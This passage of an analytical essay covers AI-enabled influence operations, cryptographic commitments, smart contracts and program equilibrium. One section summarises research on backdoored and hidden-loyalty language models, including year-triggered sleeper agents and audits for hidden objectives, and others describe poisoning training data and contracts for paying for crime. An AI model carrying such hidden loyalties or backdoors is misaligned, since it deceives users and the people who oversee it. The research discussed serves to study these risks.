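The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated its accusation to users who asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a data void, a subject on which reliable information doesn't exist yet. Reporters had not had time to publish a rebuttal, so most of the available information was the false claim. It isn't clear that the Russian operators intended chatbots to repeat it.

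Others do seem to write for machines. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, copies articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant for the programs that collect text for AI models, and call the tactic "LLM grooming". Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested whether it works by auditing four chatbots. They found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly with a warning. They too concluded that gaps in good information explain the failures better than grooming does.

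Text that enters a model's training may have a deeper effect than text the model finds in a search. Schroeder and colleagues report research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Further training on such material made open models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. A government that controls its domestic press can therefore influence models by publishing a great deal, even without planning to.

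#### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves the interests of someone other than its user and its declared owner. An employee, a chief executive or a foreign agency could train such a loyalty into it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats hidden loyalties as a way for a small group to seize power, but an assistant with one could also just tilt its advice in favor of whoever it secretly serves. Unlike a falsehood planted in a news story, which a correction can fix, a hidden loyalty has to be found in the model's weights and trained out.

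Experiments suggest that both steps are difficult. Researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data. Outsiders usually lack this access to commercial models. There is no confirmed case of a widely used assistant with a deliberate political loyalty.

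A loyal assistant would largely solve the problem of attention. If 10 million voters consulted it and its advice changed only one vote in a thousand, a twentieth of the effect in the American experiment, it would shift 10,000 votes. It would have to tilt its answers very slightly to stay hidden, because thousands of people compare chatbots' answers on politics. A company caught doing this could lose most of its customers.

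### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that people overrate the danger of AI-made falsehoods. Propagandists already produce far more misinformation than anyone reads, so more or better misinformation changes little. The people who consume most of it seek it out and tend to agree with it already.

Much of the later evidence fits this view. The Russian accounts of 2016 mostly reached a small group, and the fake accounts of 2026 got a tiny share of views. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves observe that how many people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, and that few people outside a paid survey would spend 14 minutes in such a conversation. On this view, the people who already have the public's attention hold the power over opinion. Domestic politicians are among the biggest sources of misleading claims,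 and platforms decide which of them people see.

One reply is that an operator can reach people through someone else's audience, as Storm-1516 did through three large accounts and then, perhaps by accident, through the chatbots. Another is that elites are also a target. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits what a swarm could reach directly, but journalists, officials and religious leaders are heavily represented among those users. Schroeder and colleagues warn that such people may mistake a fake consensus online for national opinion and spread it by radio and word of mouth.

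Covert influence can also do harm without persuading anyone. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or an election official until that person gave up public life. This can work even if nobody but the victim reads the messages, and the victim can't easily ignore them.

So far, the sceptics have the stronger case about mass opinion. Their case is weaker for small groups, close votes and AI assistants, where attention is less scarce, but nobody has shown a real campaign succeeding there either.

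### Detection and proof of personhood

Platforms find fake networks mainly by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. One profile that Cyabra found in Kansas had posted nearly 11,000 messages since April, often several at exactly the same time. A swarm that varied its hours, slang and opinions would be much harder to spot. Detection is weaker still in languages with little training data, because detection software makes more mistakes in them, though AI personas do too.

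When fake accounts are rare, even a good detector wrongly flags many genuine users. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts are fake, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of genuine accounts. It would flag 9,500 fake accounts and 99,900 genuine ones, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be genuine. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for coordination between accounts instead of judging whether posts are true. They expect this to make swarms more expensive and riskier to run, but not to stop all of them.

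The alternative is to have users prove they are human. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that a trusted body, such as a government, check each person once and issue them one digital credential. People could then show a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are, and the website could limit the number of accounts per credential so that an operator could no longer create 10,000 personas at will.

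A state could still rent credentials from real people. At $50 each, 10,000 credentials would cost $500,000, which a state can easily afford, though it would have to trust 10,000 people to keep quiet. A government that issues credentials could also invent citizens to hold them, so websites would have to decide which governments to trust. The scheme also doesn't address paid influencers, or real supporters who post what an AI has written for them.

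### What secrecy costs the operator

A hidden campaign, like secret access to a rival's computers, can't serve as a threat, because revealing it would let the target look for the accounts and warn the public. The target also couldn't check a promise to stop, since an abandoned persona looks the same as one that is inactive only for now.

A campaign gets harder to keep secret as it grows. If each persona has a 0.1% chance per month of being exposed, and investigators can trace the whole network from any one of them, a network of 100 has about a 10% chance of exposure each month, and a network of 1,000 has a 63% chance. An operator that gains 3 units from a hidden campaign and loses 10 from an exposed one should run it only while the chance of exposure is below 23%. AI makes the extra 900 personas almost free, but the larger network's risk of exposure is still too high for this operator.

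Operators differ in how much they mind being exposed. According to Zerkalo.az, American officials say China takes care to avoid exposure, while Russia and Iran worry about it less. An operator that wants a particular law passed has to stay hidden, but one that mainly wants people to distrust what they read may gain from being caught, because each discovery gives readers another reason for doubt.

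Exposure can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the campaign. Suppose 9,000 citizens are protesting online against a new military base, and a foreign government secretly adds 1,000 personas on their side. Once investigators find the personas, the base's supporters can dismiss all 10,000 as foreign puppets. If the foreign government wanted to stop the base, it has discredited the citizens who might have stopped it.

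The same can happen without a campaign. A government that knows its rival could run a swarm can dismiss any awkward protest as the work of one, and the protesters will struggle to prove otherwise. The government may also sincerely believe this and ignore a real warning about what its own public will accept. The rival then finds it harder to get an honest message across, just as A lost its inspections in the first example because B thought A might have a tool for abusing them.

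## What cryptography can bind and what it cannot

Many of the failures described so far happen because one side can't prove to the other that, for example, it has no tool for abusing an inspection or that it will keep a promise. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting and checking information, can supply some of these proofs. People can easily expect too much of it, partly because cryptographers and strategists mean different things by "commitment".

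A strategic commitment restricts or penalises a future choice, as B's garrison did on the island. A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of information now, hides it, and lets its owner reveal it later in a way that others can check. Suppose A makes a cryptographic commitment to the sentence "I will not copy your software" before inspecting B's data centre. Revealing the sentence later would only prove that A had written it before the inspection. A still gets 3 from copying the software and 2 from leaving it alone, so it copies the software.

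A strategic commitment works because the other side sees it, so hiding it can defeat its purpose. If B had cryptographically sealed its decision to defend the island instead of stationing a garrison there, A would have seen only a string of digits and taken the island.

### Fixing a value without showing it

Most cryptographic commitments today use a hash function, which turns any text or file into a number of fixed length. Anyone can compute the hash of a text quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

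Suppose A and B agree to declare how many missile launchers they have, but neither wants to go first, because the other could then adjust its own figure. A has 300. It picks a long random number, hashes "300" together with that number, and publishes the hash. B does the same with its own figure. Once both hashes are public, each side reveals its figure and random number, and the other recomputes the hash to check them.

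Without the random number, B could hash every figure from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matched. With it, B learns nothing useful from the hash, which is the hiding property. A also can't find a different figure that fits the hash it has published, which is the binding property. The rivals can therefore declare their figures as if at the same moment. Either figure may still be false, since the hash only stops A from changing its figure after committing to it.

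#### Tossing a coin by telephone

Manuel Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) uses a commitment to let two people who distrust each other toss a coin. Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. If Alice tossed a coin, Bob would have to take her word for the result. Instead, Bob picks two secret prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, and sends Alice their product, 77.

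1. Alice secretly picks a whole number below half of 77, say 9. She squares it to get 81, divides by 77 and sends Bob the remainder, 4.
2. Two numbers in that range lead to 4, namely 2 and 9. Bob can't tell which one Alice picked, so he guesses whether it is even or odd. He says even.
3. Alice reveals the 9. Bob checks that it leads to 4 and sees that he has lost.

If Bob had said odd, Alice would have liked to claim that she picked 2. With a product as small as 77 she could easily find the 2, but with primes of 80 digits each, finding it is as hard as splitting the product back into its primes. (The full protocol uses a slightly more complicated test than even or odd, because the two candidates aren't always one of each.)

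Blum assumed that a thousand of the best computers of 1980 couldn't factor such a product within five years, and he ruled out disputes about tosses more than five years old. Researchers factored a 160-digit product in 2003, after which Alice could have lied about her old tosses. A commitment that has to last as long as a treaty must withstand the computers built during that time.

Cryptography also can't stop Alice from quitting once she hears Bob's guess and knows she has lost. Blum therefore has both players sign their messages and adds a judge who can force them to complete the protocol. The judge's rules are so exact that Blum thought a computer could apply them. But someone still has to take the car if the loser has it and won't give it up. Similarly, a country that loses a draw for a territory could use its army to keep the territory.

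### Proving a claim without revealing why it is true

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff with introducing the idea in the 1980s.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, illustrate their protocol with marbles. Alice has two bags of 30 marbles and wants to convince Bob that the bags hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Each bucket in the remaining pair holds, say, 5,417 marbles. Alice pours one bag into each, and Bob counts 5,447 in both. He has good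 reason to think the bags matched, but he can't tell how many marbles came from them.

If the bags held 30 and 32, Alice would need a pair of buckets that differed by two, and Bob would have to leave exactly that pair uncounted, which happens one time in ten. Three rounds cut her chance of going undetected to one in a thousand, and Bob can make his remaining doubt as small as he likes by adding rounds.

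Digital versions can prove any statement that a computer can check. For example, they can prove that the figure in a sealed declaration is below 1,000. In the inspection example, this gives B the new move of sending A a proof that its records satisfy the agreement. A then never enters the building, so it can't copy B's software, and both sides get 2. But the proof covers only the records, which B may have falsified.

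### Comparing secrets

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets while revealing only the result. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced it in 1982 with the problem of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their wealth.

Two people can use boxes to compare their wealth without revealing the amounts, if the numbers are small. Say Alice has 6 million, Bob has 4 million, and both know that neither has more than 10 million. Alice numbers ten boxes and puts a slip in each, marked "yes" if she has at least that many millions and "no" if she doesn't. Boxes 1 to 6 therefore contain "yes" and boxes 7 to 10 contain "no". Bob, alone with the closed boxes, keeps box 4, removes its number and destroys the other boxes. They open it together and read "yes", so both know that Alice has at least as much as Bob. Alice doesn't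 know which box he kept, and Bob never saw inside the others. Yao achieved the same result with encrypted messages. Bob can read only one of them, and Alice can't tell which one.

Two states could use this to find out whether a peaceful bargain exists. In the first territorial dispute, A would accept any share above 50 and B any share above 30. A program could take these two minimums in secret and, if they add up to 100 or less, give each side its minimum plus half of what is left. If both sides enter their true minimums, A gets 60 and B gets 40. But A can get 64 by claiming a minimum of 58. If both sides exaggerate and enter 62 and 42, the total passes 100 and the program reports that there is no deal. The negotiation fails even though the entries stay secret, because each side still has the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon described.

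Comparing secrets is more useful when nobody gains by lying. Two allied navies, for example, could keep their submarines' planned routes secret from each other and still check whether the routes cross.

### Paying automatically

A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that moves digital assets when stated conditions are met. *The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) treats it as a party that can be trusted to follow its rules but not to keep a secret. Many computers run the program and must agree on the result, so no single participant can stop or change it, and everything it stores is public.

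A smart contract can replace Blum's judge. If the car is worth $10,000, Alice and Bob can each deposit $12,000 before the toss, and if either stops responding, the contract gives that person's deposit to the other. Alice would then rather lose the car than her deposit, so she finishes the toss.

#### How large a deposit has to be

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

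| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Before playing, each player puts a deposit D into a contract that destroys the deposit of anyone it detects defecting. If it detects defection with probability q, a defector loses qD on average. Against a player who cooperates, defecting then brings an average of 5 − qD, while cooperating brings 3, so cooperating is better when qD is above 2. Against a player who defects, defecting brings 1 − qD and cooperating brings 0, so cooperating is better when qD is above 1. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does if qD is above 2. This requires a deposit above 2 if detection is certain, and above 4 if detection has probability 1/2.

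A real contract would sometimes also punish honest players. If an honest player loses its deposit with probability f, cheating adds only (q − f)D to a player's expected loss, and this must exceed 2 to deter cheating. Honest players also lose fD on average. That loss must stay below 2, or they would do better with no agreement, which gives them 1 each. Both conditions can hold only if f is less than half of q. With a 50% chance of catching a cheat and a 10% chance of punishing an honest player, any deposit between 5 and 20 works. If the chance of punishing an honest player rises to 30%, no deposit works.

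Who receives a forfeited deposit also matters, because if the contract paid it to the other player, that player would have a reason to fake evidence of cheating.

#### What could a state deposit?

A deposit might be affordable in a limited dispute. In the earlier commitment problem, A wanted to promise B 35 and keep 65, but could later get 80 by force. Breaking the promise would gain A 15, and the seizure of territory would be obvious to everyone. A deposit worth slightly more than 15% of the disputed territory would therefore make the promise believable.

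A deposit is a weaker deterrent when cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage, because a state that gained one could force others to return its deposit, or might no longer care about the money. If dominance is valued at 1,000, the chance of detection is one half, and the winner has an 80% chance of getting its deposit back even if it is caught, the deposit has to exceed 1,000 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 10,000, ten times the value of dominance.

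In 2022 Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. Russia hadn't pledged the reserves as a deposit, and its leaders may not have expected the freeze, but the case suggests that a state will accept losses on that scale when it thinks its vital interests are at stake. Deposits look more promising for small violations, such as exceeding a monthly limit on computing power, provided somebody catches each one before the gains add up.

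### What a program can't see or seize

A program on a ledger can check a hash or a signature, but it can't detect whether a missile has left its silo. For that it relies on an oracle, which is a person, sensor or service that reports facts from outside the ledger. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one that both sides can trust. This problem is already expensive in ordinary finance. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports that 41 oracle manipulation attacks cost financial services on shared ledgers over $400 million in 2022.

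One widely used oracle, UMA, relies on money to keep people honest. Someone posts a claim together with a bond, and the system accepts the claim unless someone challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on challenged claims, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose money. People dispute only about 1.5% of claims. The design assumes that buying enough tokens to swing a vote would cost more than a false result could earn. That may be true of a bet on an election, but a state that wanted to avoid losing a deposit of many billions, or to hide its preparations for a war, could outspend the honest voters.

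The other limit is that a contract can seize or destroy only what it controls, such as a deposit. It can't call back an army or shut down a data centre. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda describes two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Even if each robot can inspect the other's program, neither knows whether that program's output actually controls which button the other presses.

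### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear disarmament is a hard test of these tools because inspectors counting warheads must confirm that the physical object in a container is a warhead without seeing its design, which would be dangerous to reveal. Past treaties counted missiles and bombers and had no reliable way to verify that a state had dismantled its warheads, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*.

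Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It works like the marbles, with neutrons passing through the warhead and leaving bubbles in a set of detectors.

1. The host, which owns the warheads, presents one reference warhead and other items that it says are identical.
2. In private, it preloads the detectors with a negative image of the reference warhead, so that a spot where many neutrons would get through starts with few bubbles.
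3. The inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors go with which item.
4. A neutron beam passes through each item, and both sides count the bubbles.

Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,200 bubbles per detector, and the reference warhead alone would produce 700 in one of them. The host preloads that detector with 500. An item that matches the reference warhead brings every detector to about 1,200, so the inspector sees a nearly uniform count that contains no information about the design. A fake that produced 800 would bring the count in that detector to 1,300, which is 100 too many, while random variation is usually only about 35.

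A host could prepare a second negative to match its fake, but it escapes detection only if the inspector happens to pair the two. With one reference and one other item, this happens half the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a working version, with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. An arrangement identical to the reference produced only random variation. The method clearly detected a left-to-right swap of the cubes, an added steel cube and a missing one. The result was less clear when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine item would give a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the test.

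The experiment supports the physics, but the method shows only that items are alike, not that they are warheads. A panel at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already pointed this out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). If every item, including the reference, were an empty container, they would all pass. Better physics can't solve this. Somebody has to vouch for the reference warhead, which is the oracle problem again.

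Glaser and his co-authors suggest taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile. A host could plant a fake on that missile beforehand, so the panel proposes that the inspector choose several missiles at random from a large field and compare their warheads. To defeat this check, the host would have to leave much of its arsenal unarmed.

Marleau and colleagues also worried about leaks. If an item sits slightly out of position, the outlines of its parts can show up in the picture, and if the neutron source fails, the inspector sees the whole negative. A computer can repeat a digital proof hundreds of times, but each of these measurements might take tens of minutes to hours. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes the best protocol as still not fully worked out after decades of research.

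A cryptographic protocol would give inspectors better information about declared warheads, which a state needs to follow the plan "we disarm for as long as you do". Even a flawless protocol would not reveal warheads that the host never declared, and no contract could dismantle a warhead if the host refused.

### Contracts for crime and extortion

Someone who wants to pay a stranger to commit a crime has to trust the stranger, or an intermediary who may be working for the police. Juels and colleagues investigated whether a smart contract could replace that trust. In one design, the contract offers a reward for the secret key of a company that vouches for websites' identities. The thief submits the encrypted key with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the right one, and the contract pays. They found that computing the proof would take minutes and cost less than a dollar. In another design, the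 contract pays for a physical attack once a trusted news feed reports it. To claim the reward, the attacker must have sealed details of the attack in a cryptographic commitment beforehand.

These contracts would let people commission harm without knowing anyone willing to do it. A state could use one to buy a rival's secrets without its officers meeting the seller.

They also have weaknesses. In the simplest version of the first design, the company can cancel its key and then hand it in to collect the reward itself. Juels and colleagues fix this by cutting the reward if the company cancels the key early. The terms are public, so a target may see that someone has offered a reward for its key. A contract for a physical attack depends on a news feed, whose operator can refuse to take part. Payments leave a permanent record, and criminals struggle to turn large sums into ordinary money without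 revealing who they are. The paper presents designs and tests of their components, not crimes actually committed this way.

Extortion may be the more natural use, because an extortionist needs the victim to believe a promise. Suppose criminals lock records worth 10 to a hospital and demand 4 for the key. If the hospital sees only a 30% chance that they will deliver it, the hospital expects to recover 3 by paying 4, so it refuses. A contract that releases the money only in exchange for a working key raises that chance to 100%, so the hospital gains 6 by paying. The contract benefits a hospital already under attack, but it leaves hospitals as a group worse off because attacking them becomes profitable.

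A contract can also strengthen the threat. An extortionist with stolen documents may be reluctant to publish them, since publishing creates evidence. It can make its threat more credible by depositing money that the contract destroys unless the victim pays or the documents appear. But the extortionist can't prove that it has deleted its copies, so a victim who pays may face the same demand a year later, which makes paying less attractive.

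As a countermeasure, Juels and colleagues propose giving a group of authorities the power to remove criminal contracts. That power would also weaken honest contracts, because the same group could remove one that held two states' deposits. Even without such a group, a ledger's users can agree to reverse what a contract did. In 2016 a thief exploited a mistake in the code of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and took about $50 million. Most users of Ethereum, the ledger the fund ran on, agreed to change the ledger's history and return the money.

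### What AI adds

AI makes smart contracts easier to write and check. It can draft the code and test it against far more situations than a team of lawyers and programmers would have time to consider. Attackers can also use AI to look for mistakes, and these contracts are unusually exposed because their code is public, they hold money, and the parties often can't change them after launch. The parties therefore need to find serious flaws before they deposit money, whereas the makers of ordinary software fix many flaws later.

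#### AI judges

An AI model could serve as an oracle by reading the evidence and deciding whether someone broke an agreement. Kota tested this on 1,189 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on real events. Three models answered separately, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. The vote added little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Letting them debate cut accuracy to about 76%, because confident but wrong answers led other models to abandon correct ones. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time, so Kota recommends sending the other questions to people.

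*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that models were poor at predicting which bets people would dispute but settled the disputes consistently. The models tested were small or already dated, and newer ones would probably do better.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, even a judge with 83% accuracy would be good enough in theory. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, q is 0.83 and f is 0.17, so a deposit just above 3 is enough and honest players lose about 0.5 on average. But a state with $100 billion on deposit would find it hard to accept a 17% chance of losing it while innocent. The test questions also concerned public events that nobody was trying to hide from the models. A state that wanted to save its deposit could plant false reports, and the judge might pick them up, as chatbots did with the fabricated accusation against James Talarico.

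#### Proofs about AI computations

If two states agree to let an AI model judge between them, each has to know that the other hasn't swapped in a model that favors its own side. A proof of inference can show this. The model's owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights once, then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it from the given input.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical, citing a system that took 2,646 seconds (about 44 minutes) per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof covering 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. The two systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so comparing their times directly exaggerates the progress. After adjusting for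 model size and length, Solberg finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than the 2024 system zkLLM.

At this price, a million tokens cost about $16 to prove. Proving an answer still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it, which is acceptable for a treaty's judge but not for everything a state does with AI. Proving time depends heavily on the method and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 to 526 seconds for versions of GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, on ordinary processors and with only 16 tokens of context.

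Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. They also apply to a simplified, integer-only version of the model, whose first choice of next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the weights hidden and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default it proves only one token per request. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs much less computation and takes a verifier about 12 milliseconds. It opens only selected parts of the model's computation, so a single check could miss cheating elsewhere.

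A published commitment to a model's weights could also help thieves. Someone who stole the file could hash it and show a buyer that the hash matched the commitment, unless the owner had hashed the weights together with a random number and kept that number secret.

States may care more about which models a rival trains than about the individual answers those models give. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs about training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens, not counting the time needed to commit to the weights. Leading models train on trillions of tokens. At the slowest speed, one machine would need about 80,000 years to cover 10 trillion tokens, so inspectors would have to rely on spot checks.

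Cryptographic proofs cover only the computations that a state chooses to submit. A state could prove that an answer came from an approved model while training a forbidden one in another building. Its rival would need spies, satellites, inspectors or checks built into the chips to find the other building.

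## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A conditional commitment, such as "We will disarm if you are bound to disarm," can deter cheating without a deposit that the cheater would lose, because what one side does depends on what the other has bound itself to do. People struggle to make such commitments believable because nobody can inspect a leader's mind to check what the leader will do.

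An AI agent is software, so its owner can share its instructions with the other side, who can then read, copy and run them to see what the agent would do in a given situation. Outsiders can also inspect institutions, but less fully. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that outsiders can read a government's constitution, laws and policies, such as a refusal to negotiate with terrorists. But they can't run a copy of the government to find out whether it will stick to them.

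### Programs that read each other

Suppose two players face the last section's Prisoner's Dilemma only once, with 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. Each player submits a program to play for it, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. Both players submit this one:

*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

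The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. Several researchers came up with this idea independently from 1984 onwards. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named it program equilibrium, meaning a set of programs from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a repeated game, players punish a defector in later rounds, but here the punishment comes in the same round, because the other program reads the defector's code before it acts.

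The programs add a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. If player 2 submits a program that always defects, player 1 can do no better than to defect too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if no player chooses at random in an equilibrium of the original game, it remains an equilibrium when programs play the game.

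Exact matching is also fragile. As Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a program that requires an exact match would defect against one that differs only by a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. It would also defect against one written as "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", although that program follows the same rule. The players can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, which is realistic for a short program but not for two large systems that rivals have built separately over several years.

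### Cooperation by proof

One fix is to have each program base its choice on what the other will do, rather than on how the other's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it as long as its logic proves only true statements, because it never cooperates with an opponent that will defect.

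It is less obvious what happens when two of these programs meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to go round in a circle. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, breaks the circle:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program would find it and therefore cooperate.
2. So if the statement "both programs cooperate" is provable, it is true. Anyone can prove this much by reading the two programs.
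3. Löb's theorem says that if a system of logic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each program finds it, and both cooperate.

The argument resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. A more trusting-sounding program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The same four steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", show that two of these programs defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when the trusting program meets the original one, the trusting program cooperates and the original defects, so the trusting player gets 0.

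The first version of the argument applied only to programs that can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version for programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length. Two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

Proving anything about an arbitrary program is very hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

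### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the opponent's move. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simple program that avoids an endless loop of simulations. The program cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If e is 0.05 and two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain is 20 runs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each one above it copies that move, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

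A program that always defects does badly against this one. It meets cooperation 5% of the time and defection 95% of the time, so it earns

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting only now and then doesn't pay either. An opponent that cooperates half the time earns about 2.34, and one that cooperates 95% of the time earns about 2.96. With these payoffs, two copies of the program are in equilibrium for any e up to one third. A smaller e gives less away to defectors but makes the simulations longer. At 0.01, the average chain has 100 runs.

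Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program treats two programs alike if they behave alike, so stray comments in their code make no difference. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that his program and the proof-searching one cooperate with each other, so the two sides needn't choose the same repair.

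Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) say in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the method doesn't generally work with three or more players. One difficulty is that, with three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each of those has two more. With e at 0.05, the expected number of runs grows by a factor of 1.9 at every level, so the simulation may never finish.

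### Almost any bargain can be stable

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that in a two-player game, such commitments can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least the payoff it can secure whatever the other side does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 1.

Many of these outcomes are unfair. Suppose player 1's program always cooperates, player 2's cooperates 60% of the time, and each program defects if the other side submits anything but the agreed program. Player 1 averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and player 2 averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. Player 1 would get at most 1 by switching programs, so it has no reason to switch. Even if player 2's agreed program cooperated only 40% of the time, player 1 would average 1.2 and still have no reason to switch.

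The theorem therefore implies that the players' dispute comes earlier, and is over which pair of programs to submit rather than whether anyone will keep a promise.

It also assumes that each side knows what the other wants. In Fearon's model, war can come about because B knows its own cost of fighting and A does not, and A can't learn that cost by reading B's program if the program doesn't contain it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to agents that can also reveal private information conditionally. B's agent could disclose its true cost on the condition that A's agent is bound not to use the figure to demand more. Both agents would need a way to prove that the figures they disclose are true.

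### The commitment race

If almost any bargain can be stable, each side has reason to be first to commit to the one it prefers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the danger in a post called *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). The argument runs as follows:

1. In some disputes, a side gets more by committing to a tough demand first, provided the other side sees the commitment in time.
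2. Both sides care only about the consequences of their choices. A side that sees a tough commitment gives in if resisting would cost it more, even if its rival made the commitment to exploit it.
3. AI agents may be able to bind themselves quickly, for example by rewriting their own code.
4. Each side therefore hurries to commit before the other does, and before it knows much about the other.
5. Demands made in such a hurry may be incompatible, and by then neither side can back down.

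The game of Chicken shows how this works. Two states, A and B, dispute a sea lane, and each can press its full claim or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B holds back | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A presses** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A visibly commits to pressing, B gets 1 by holding back and −10 by pressing, so it holds back and A gets 5. B can do the same to A. If both commit before either sees the other's commitment, both get −10.

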